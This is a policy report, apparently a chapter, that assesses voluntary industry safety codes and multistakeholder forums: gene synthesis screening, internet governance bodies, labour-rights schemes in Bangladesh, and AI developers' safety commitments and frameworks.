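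Estimates of how much of the market the code covers depend on whether they count capacity or suppliers. The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Both figures can be right if the members are much larger than the rest. Some suppliers may also screen without saying so. When a single shipment could cause the harm, though, the number of suppliers outside the code matters more than their share of sales.

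Suppliers outside the code also have a commercial advantage. Screening takes staff and time, and it holds up some honest customers. Zakaria and colleagues point out that a company that free-rides by screening little or not at all can charge less, deliver faster and ask for less paperwork. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large American supplier, as saying that most companies in the business are "good actors" but that some are not.

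The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a standards body in Geneva, tries to shrink that advantage by making screening cheaper. It runs the Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool developed with experts from four continents, and brings suppliers and others together to agree on what they should screen for. It's also helping to write a standard for customer checks that an auditor could verify. IBBIS cannot make anyone take part. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes the Common Mechanism, concedes that suppliers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. ISO 20688-2, an international technical standard published in 2024, also includes screening requirements, but no country has to adopt it.

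### Whether suppliers stop dangerous orders

Researchers can test this code more directly than most by placing orders that suppliers should stop. Zakaria and colleagues report a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped genetic material from a dangerous virus, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested.

| | Tested | Stopped the order | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Other suppliers | 25 | 1 | 24 |
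| All | 38 | 2 | 36 |

Each group had one refusal, so the test provides no evidence that members did better. The test was demanding, and suppliers may well stop more of the simpler cases, so the result does not measure the share of all dangerous orders that get through. It also does not prove that the 12 members ignored their code. A company can follow a screening procedure and still ship something harmful, much as a chemical company could hold a certificate for its management system without polluting less. The test does show that membership was not a reliable sign of safety, and that the industry needed outsiders to find this out.

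Sentinel Bio, a fund that pays for work against pandemics, has set 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). So far, about 10% screen both, counting only visible screening, and about 5% identified dangerous sequences in the test of 38 suppliers.

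### From code to law

The code has led to public rules, but they took more than a decade and are still incomplete. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary and, Loke remarks, weaker than the standards the companies had already written for themselves. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, but it came 15 months late. In the meantime American suppliers had no legal duty to screen.

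The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, is much stronger. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening tools verified by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also run its own tests of suppliers, whereas earlier rules let companies vouch for themselves. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work.

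| | Rules in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from it |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | If it passes, every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue |

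Like the rules that followed Asilomar, the current American rules apply through federal research funding and do not reach work done without it. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. The Senate bill dates from January 2026. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Such a law could matter abroad, because Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA.

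In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI leaders had a reason to sign because their models may help people design dangerous sequences, and screening offers a later chance to stop those people when they order the DNA. The manufacturers also had a commercial reason. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) observes that many leading firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill, so the law would add little to their costs but much more to those of their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules of this kind can entrench large companies. That risk is a reason to keep screening tools cheap for small suppliers, but a weak reason to exempt them from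 screening.

It is unclear how much of this the code caused. The code gave officials a working procedure to copy and created a group of companies that gained from making that procedure compulsory, but the urgency came from elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, including reports, letters and bills. The government did very little for most of the years when the industry had only its code. Mehta and Hopkins link the later surge to the coronavirus pandemic, AI and fear of foreign weapons programmes.

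### How rare the successes are

In a study published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, Loke looked for earlier attempts by scientists or companies to reduce the risks of a technology without much government involvement. He collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether the case concerned a technology. Seven looked similar enough to AI development, but he dropped one for lack of information.

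The two he judged most successful of the remaining six were Asilomar and the campaign by Leo Szilard and fellow physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research out of journals that Germany could read. Biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous papers had low to moderate success, and efforts in synthetic biology and nanotechnology failed. The DNA manufacturers' code is also among the six.

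Loke found five factors that seemed to help:

- The danger was vivid, as it was to physicists once war had begun.
- Government looked likely to step in if nobody else did, though this was missing in Szilard's case.
- The field or industry was small.
- Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers gave their support.
- Respected scientists backed the effort, even if others of equal standing opposed it.

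The most successful efforts had nearly all of these to a high degree. Governments usually wrote the rules down afterwards, as NIH did after Asilomar and Congress did for nuclear secrets in 1946.

The list is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Loke calls the work unpolished and the scores subjective, and says he has too few cases, several of them from biology, to separate one factor from another. He presents the factors as making attempts more likely, but he studied only cases where someone made an attempt. To learn what prompts one, he would also have needed to study dangerous technologies whose makers never tried.

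His clearest finding is that cases are rare. He thinks this is mostly because few powerful technologies have both peaceful and harmful uses, and governments developed many of those that do. A field that meets the condition of being small can also outgrow it. Loke suspected in 2021 that AI as a whole was already too large for this kind of restraint, but thought the prospects were better among the few groups trying to build the most general systems. A coordinated slowdown of AI would have to include those groups.

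## Reviews of multistakeholder forums

The biologists at Asilomar and the companies that make DNA wrote their rules largely among themselves. Multistakeholder bodies, which also include outsiders, have worked best when they controlled something their members could not do without.

### The internet's technical bodies

ICANN, a California nonprofit, has run the domain name system since 1998. It decides which endings, such as .com and .org, appear in the root zone, the master list that computers use to find every address on the internet.

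New rules for most of these domain endings start in a council that represents domain companies, other businesses and non-commercial users. A working group drafts recommendations, the public comments on them, and the council votes. If a large majority of the council is in favour, ICANN's board can reject the recommendations only by a vote of more than two-thirds. Governments advise the board through a separate committee. The board can reject advice that no government opposes only by a 60% vote, and only after looking for a compromise.

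ICANN's rules bind companies through contracts. A company that breaks its contract can lose the right to sell domain names, and a domain ending removed from the root zone would stop working for nearly all users. ICANN can impose penalties this heavy, which most trade associations cannot, because it controls a resource with no practical substitute.

Protests by outsiders have sometimes succeeded. In 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the operator of .org to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities with .org addresses protested, California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and in April 2020 ICANN blocked the sale. The attorney general supervises California's nonprofits, including ICANN, so the protesters had a powerful ally. For its first 18 years, until 2016, ICANN also worked under a contract with the US government, which could have given the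 job to someone else.

ICANN has done worse when its participants wanted opposite things. Police and trademark owners wanted a public register showing who owned each domain name, while privacy advocates wanted to hide personal details. They argued for well over a decade. In May 2018 the board adopted emergency rules that hid most of the details, a week before a European privacy law with heavy fines took effect.

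The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards and has no such contracts. Anyone can join a working group by signing up to its mailing list, and people take part as individuals, though employers often pay for their time. The groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, which means a chair judges whether the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if it did not accept them all. The draft then goes to the whole IETF for comment and to a steering group for approval.

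IETF standards are voluntary, but equipment that doesn't follow the common ones cannot communicate with other equipment, so a company gains nothing by ignoring them. Standards without this advantage spread less widely. In 2000 the IETF recommended that networks block outgoing traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to overwhelm websites. Many networks still don't, because each one pays for its own blocking while other networks benefit. Most safety precautions have the same problem, so the IETF's success is a poor guide to how well a safety forum with equally open procedures would work.

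Governments created the UN's Internet Governance Forum at a 2005 summit in Tunis, gave it no oversight function and made its discussions non-binding. It has met every year since 2006, and anyone can propose a session. It offers no contracts or technical standards and does no checking. Governments value it enough to have renewed it twice and made it permanent in December 2025, but that does not show that any company changed its conduct because of it.

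### MSI Integrity's verdict

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 bodies that set international standards for companies, from the Forest Stewardship Council to Fairtrade International. To qualify, a body had to include several kinds of stakeholder in its governance, set a cross-border standard that affected human rights, and have some way of assuring outsiders that members complied. MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. It judged the bodies on their influence, participation, standards, monitoring, remedies and impact, and concluded that this "grand experiment" had failed to protect human rights.

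Campaign groups had votes, but they generally needed companies' support to pass a major reform. They also had less money and fewer staff, so opponents could exhaust them by delaying. The people the rules were meant to protect, such as farm workers, rarely had seats on the governing bodies and did not hold a majority on any of them. Ayres and Braithwaite had expected outsiders to be weak when they lacked money and the power to act.

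Monitoring was also weak. Most of the bodies did not require unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity examined the procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest bodies, and none of them dealt with all the difficulties a worker may face in reporting abuse, such as fear of reprisals or the lack of an independent interpreter. Of the 18 bodies with the power to discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled.

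An announced audit can fail badly, as one did at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi. In August 2012 auditors certified the factory under the standard of Social Accountability International, one of the 40 bodies. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

Victims had little chance of a remedy. MSI Integrity counted 27 bodies with a complaints procedure. Of these, only seven disclosed the outcomes, six offered complainants any help, and three required consulting the victim about the remedy.

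The review is more convincing about procedures than about effects. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect, and many treated the number of audits or countries covered as evidence of success. This is a serious failing in bodies that claim to protect people, but it leaves their effect unknown. For example, finding child labour in an industry with a forum does not show how much there would have been without one.

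Defenders of these bodies reply that MSI Integrity expected too much of them. Bennett Freeman, who helped create several of the forums, argues in Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. He adds that it is hard to prove that a forum prevented an abuse. ISEAL, which represents sustainability standards, points in *Response to MSI Integrity report* to a library of more than 700 studies. It says the available evidence shows benefits such as higher profits for small farmers and more tree cover, but accepts that standards alone can do only so much for human rights.

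Freeman and ISEAL both have a stake in whether forums are seen to work. MSI Integrity judged the outside research, most of it on farming and forestry, to be mixed. All three agree that forums should not replace regulation, but they disagree, mainly about whether forums are worth repairing. MSI Integrity's strongest argument against relying on them is that a label such as "responsible" or "fair" can persuade the public that someone has dealt with a problem when nobody has. But it also credits forums with building trust, spreading knowledge, and improving conduct where companies sincerely want to change.

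### The Bangladesh Accord and its rival

The garment industry in Bangladesh allows a closer comparison, because a binding agreement and a company-run scheme both provided for factory inspections there at the same time. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory complex collapsed and killed 1,134 people. European brands and two global union federations then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unions sat on its steering committee and could take a brand to arbitration for breaking its commitments. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the legal liability and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no unions on its board.

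*Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) compared the two schemes. Both inspected factories, gave each one a repair plan and cut off suppliers that refused to follow it.

| By April 2018 | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 220 | 29 |
| Factories given a first inspection | 2,022 | 836 |
| Active factories supervised | 1,631 | 666 |
| Hazards repaired | 85% | 88% |
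| Factories that had finished all repairs from the first inspection | 127 | 330 |
| Factories suspended for not making repairs | 96 | 168 |

These figures do not show that the binding agreement worked better. About half of the Alliance's active factories had finished their repairs, compared with 8% of the Accord's, and the Alliance had suspended a larger share of its suppliers. But each scheme counted its own repairs. Barrett and colleagues also describe the Alliance's finished factories as having reached "substantial completion", so the Alliance may have used a looser standard.

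Critics accused the Alliance of rating its own suppliers too generously. *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), by the International Labor Rights Forum, Worker Rights Consortium, Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, examined factories that supplied members of both the Alliance and the rival Accord. There were 175 of them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges Alliance of endorsing garment factories despite safety concerns*. Accord inspectors had found that more than half still lacked proper fire exits or an approved alarm, or had major structural problems, while the Alliance listed many of the factories as "on track". The Alliance disputed the findings. The four groups were not neutral, because they had signed the Accord as witnesses, but their comparison of two inspections of the same buildings is better evidence than each scheme's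 own totals.

A stricter test also supported the Alliance's methods. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 84 factories, run with the Alliance's member companies. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but few complied. The Alliance enforced the law at 41 of the factories first and left the other 43 until later. The 41 were chosen at random, so the comparison has no selection effect.

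J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh* reports that, towards the end of the programme, 56% of the first group had carried out at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Productivity and wages hardly changed. The improvement was greater in well-managed factories, while workers in badly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because the programme raised hopes that managers did not meet. The trial was too small and short to measure deaths, but it shows that companies can change their suppliers' conduct without a union contract, provided they check and the supplier needs their orders.

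The Accord's contract mattered more for the brands than for the factories, because it let the unions take action against brands that broke their commitments. In 2016 the unions began arbitration against two brands, and the cases ended after settlements (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). One brand, whose name remains secret, agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to the union federation IndustriALL. Anner argues in *Binding Power* (2018) that these legal duties and the unions' share of control forced buyers to change their behaviour.

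The binding agreement has also lasted longer. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and its brands hired a local company to continue monitoring. The Alliance reported that its factories had corrected 93% of their faults, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety announces end of its tenure* (2018). The Accord's successor still had 248 brands and 1,766 factories in September 2026, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards, including many beyond the original ones, and had confirmed that 81% were corrected, according to RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council changed its method of calculation in 2026, so the 81% figure does not mean that progress has slipped since 2018.

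Serious accidents became rarer while both schemes were operating. Barrett and colleagues count 17 accidents in 2013 that killed at least five people or injured at least ten, and between two and five a year from 2014 to 2017. The government also tightened its rules after the collapse, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the schemes. The schemes left out perhaps 3,000 subcontractors that had no direct dealings with Western brands. The owner of one showed the researchers detailed blueprints for a fire-prevention system. He had needed the blueprints to register with a trade association, but he had installed none of the system.

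### The Global Network Initiative

Technology companies formed the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, and other companies faced similar demands. GNI's members agreed on principles for responding when a government orders them to censor users or hand over their data.

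GNI checks its member companies every few years. Each company chooses an assessor from an approved list, and the assessor reviews the company's policies and examines how it handled particular government demands. GNI's board, which includes companies alongside the other groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time. In the 2018–19 round, GNI assessed 11 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and all 11 passed.

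A perfect pass rate could mean that members take their promises seriously or that the test is too easy. The good-faith standard makes failure unlikely, and the public sees only a summary. Freeman, a GNI co-founder, acknowledged in a Harvard Human Rights Clinic publication that the assessment leaves out companies' own decisions about what users may post and how to use customers' data. UN investigators criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred in Myanmar, but Facebook passed shortly afterwards because that role was outside the assessment's scope.

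Secrecy laws also limited GNI's oversight. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much user data American intelligence agencies were collecting through technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from GNI that October because the law prevented companies from telling other members what the government had made them do. A forum on AI and national security would face the same problem, because outsiders cannot check information that companies are barred from disclosing.

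GNI has helped set expectations for how companies handle government demands, and its members have jointly opposed internet shutdowns. No one knows how many demands companies refused because of GNI, partly because they might have refused some anyway.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and soon brought in universities, media organisations and campaign groups. It has written guidance on releasing powerful models and on labelling AI-generated images and video, but it has no system for auditing its members. Companies that support the guidance on synthetic media agree to publish case studies of how they apply it. Others can learn from these case studies, but each company is describing its own conduct.

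Two departures from the Partnership on AI in 2020 illustrate its limits. Baidu, its only large Chinese company, left after less than two years, citing the cost. In October the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved or lead them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect a body with so many corporate members to support this. Its criticism is one former member's judgment, but the Partnership had no audits it could cite in response.

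The Partnership also helped launch the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Developers and regulators can use it to notice problems before they become common. It resembles aviation's incident reporting systems, but it relies largely on news stories, so it misses failures that companies keep private.

### AI summits and the United Nations

Since 2023, governments have held AI summits and invited companies, researchers and some campaign groups. Governments sign the declarations, while the other participants advise or make promises of their own, so the summits are a looser form of multistakeholder body than ICANN.

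| Summit | What it decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | The UK and US announced institutes to test models; experts began a joint scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments agreed to link their testing institutes; companies made safety pledges | The institutes formed a network and tried joint tests |
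| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries backed a statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and UK refused | New money for AI projects in the public interest |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Wider participation by developing countries |

The summits had no inspectors and no power to penalise a country or company. The institutes had to do any checking, and they needed developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models. Britain had set up a team to study advanced AI several months before Bletchley, and the summit sped up that work.

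Each host also chose the agenda. Bletchley concentrated on extreme risks, while Paris and Delhi gave more time to investment and access. More countries took part as a result, but no permanent staff followed up on earlier promises. Before Bletchley, more than 100 civil society groups and experts complained that the organisers had shut out the people AI was already affecting. Small, private meetings can be franker and can help governments agree more quickly, but they also make it easier for companies to define the problem.

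The summits' most useful product is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led about 100 experts in producing it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members of an advisory panel. The report set out what AI could do, which risks had good evidence behind them and where experts disagreed, but it recommended no policies. Governments that want different laws can therefore still use the same account of the facts. But agreement on facts does not settle who should pay for precautions, and within two weeks of the report's release, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement.

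The UN has since created more permanent arrangements. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and its chairs summarise the discussion. Neither can inspect developers, and both exclude military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. This opposition may make it harder for the panel to get information from companies in the United States, the leading AI country, but the panel's membership gives poorer countries a say in what counts as a risk.

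### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of AI companies and other organisations to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds discussions on international affairs, then drafted ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations took part, alongside figures from government, universities and civil society.

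According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans to stay in control. They also call for developers to address "potential existential risks". According to Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), others state that caution at the frontier is common sense, that nobody should hold unaccountable power over AI, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. A company could claim to meet most of these already, just as a chemical manufacturer could claim "ongoing reduction" of waste by saving paper.

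It is unclear whether the companies have promised anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have signed on. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants and contributors, and says that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Its announcement mentions no inspections, deadlines or penalties. The confidential talks may have helped rival companies and their critics to trust one another, but the public cannot judge whether they did.

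The principles could matter more if governments turn them into firmer commitments. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November. Companies that helped write the principles would find it awkward to oppose an agreement based on them, but they could also cite the principles as a reason for governments not to go further.

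## AI developers' promises and what they did

AI developers had been making public safety promises for three years before the Dumfries House talks. The promises have dates and named signatories, so anyone can compare them with what the companies did next.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, a practice called "red-teaming", and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard unreleased models against theft and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and audio, public reports on each model's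 abilities and limits, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They used only the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%.

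| Company | Score | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study also gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% matches its scores for individual companies.

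A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing proof. Companies have good reason to keep their defences private, because describing them could help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own and so have little to protect. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more without revealing much that is sensitive.

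Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish something, so a score of zero is harder to excuse there. Two of the five points OpenAI missed were available for reporting its main model's limitations and suitable uses. These two failures are much closer to a broken promise than silence about security is.

High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but the researchers gave half the companies credit because they made no models that produced either. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let its AI Safety Institute test their models. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups,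 although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Companies earned points most easily for things they had other reasons to do. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given real authority to their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. This fits the theory that companies improve most in the conduct outsiders can see.

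### Why the top scorers belonged to the same club

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit association of companies that develop advanced AI. Its six members took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have caused little or none of this large gap.

All six members were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, so the data cannot separate the effect of joining the Forum from whatever led a company to sign early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better than those of later signatories. The commitments were also written with companies like these in mind, and dealt mainly with the dangers of the most powerful models, which Adobe and Salesforce were not trying to build. Amazon and Meta had been in the Forum for only seven months when the study period ended.

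The scoring method accounts for a small part of the gap. Companies earned a point for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks, and the seven that earned it qualified largely through their membership in the Frontier Model Forum. That point adds only about three percentage points to a company's score, so it explains at most a tenth of the gap.

The study also has no measurement from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much any company changed. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing, so it would have earned the points for that testing anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to make clear what they did because of it.

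### The Seoul pledges and the safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each said it would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out how it would look for severe risks and the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model.

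Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could improve a good deal by adopting one another's best practices, but a framework that combined all of them would still score only 52%.

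The companies had never promised to meet SaferAI's criteria, so a low grade does not prove that they broke their word. But most of the frameworks did not say what level of capability would make the company stop developing a model, and this gap bears directly on the Seoul pledge. Without such a level, outsiders cannot tell when the company should have stopped.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a broader set of grades, the *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a comparable disaster. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. But SaferAI used a different method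 and also found the plans weakest where the possible harm was greatest.

Some failures to keep promises are clear without a scoring system. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team ten months later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but didn't publish a safety report until about three weeks later, and that report was short. Sixty British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The delay caused no known harm, but the report's main purpose was to inform people when the model came out.

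### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. It publishes technical reports on topics such as writing a safety framework and testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum intends these reports partly to help companies comply with their voluntary commitments. The Forum has also helped set up a fund for safety research. In 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and worrying new capabilities.

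The Forum's work is useful to companies that would like to comply but do not know how. It is also small, as such a body should be in theory, and its members are a few large companies that know one another well. But it does not audit them or publish a judgment on whether any of them has kept its promises. It has no public equivalent of INPO's yearly meeting, where the heads of the nuclear utilities learned one another's grades. The members have agreed to share information, but this depends on each company's willingness to tell its competitors about its own failures, and outsiders cannot see how often that happens.

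### Anthropic's withdrawn guarantee

Anthropic made the most ambitious promise of any single developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them, even if that meant pausing development.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without this guarantee. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results, and that governments had done less to regulate AI than it had hoped when it wrote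 the first version.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders may learn more than they did before, but Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, so any delay now depends partly on how it compares itself with its rivals.

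This is close to the assurance problem that Gunningham described among chemical companies, where each company complies only if it expects the others to. Anthropic's later conduct supports this reading, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for rules and a slowdown that would apply to all the leading developers. A less generous reading is that the company gave up a promise just as it became expensive to keep. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Both readings may be true, and under both the promise lasted only until competition made it a commercial disadvantage.

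In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but such a clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, which a code is supposed to prevent.

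### Government testing before release

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to create a broader voluntary review of models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle, because on the first day of his second term, 17 months earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's order placing requirements on developers.

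Officials presented the resulting framework to the companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose a national-security risk and are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

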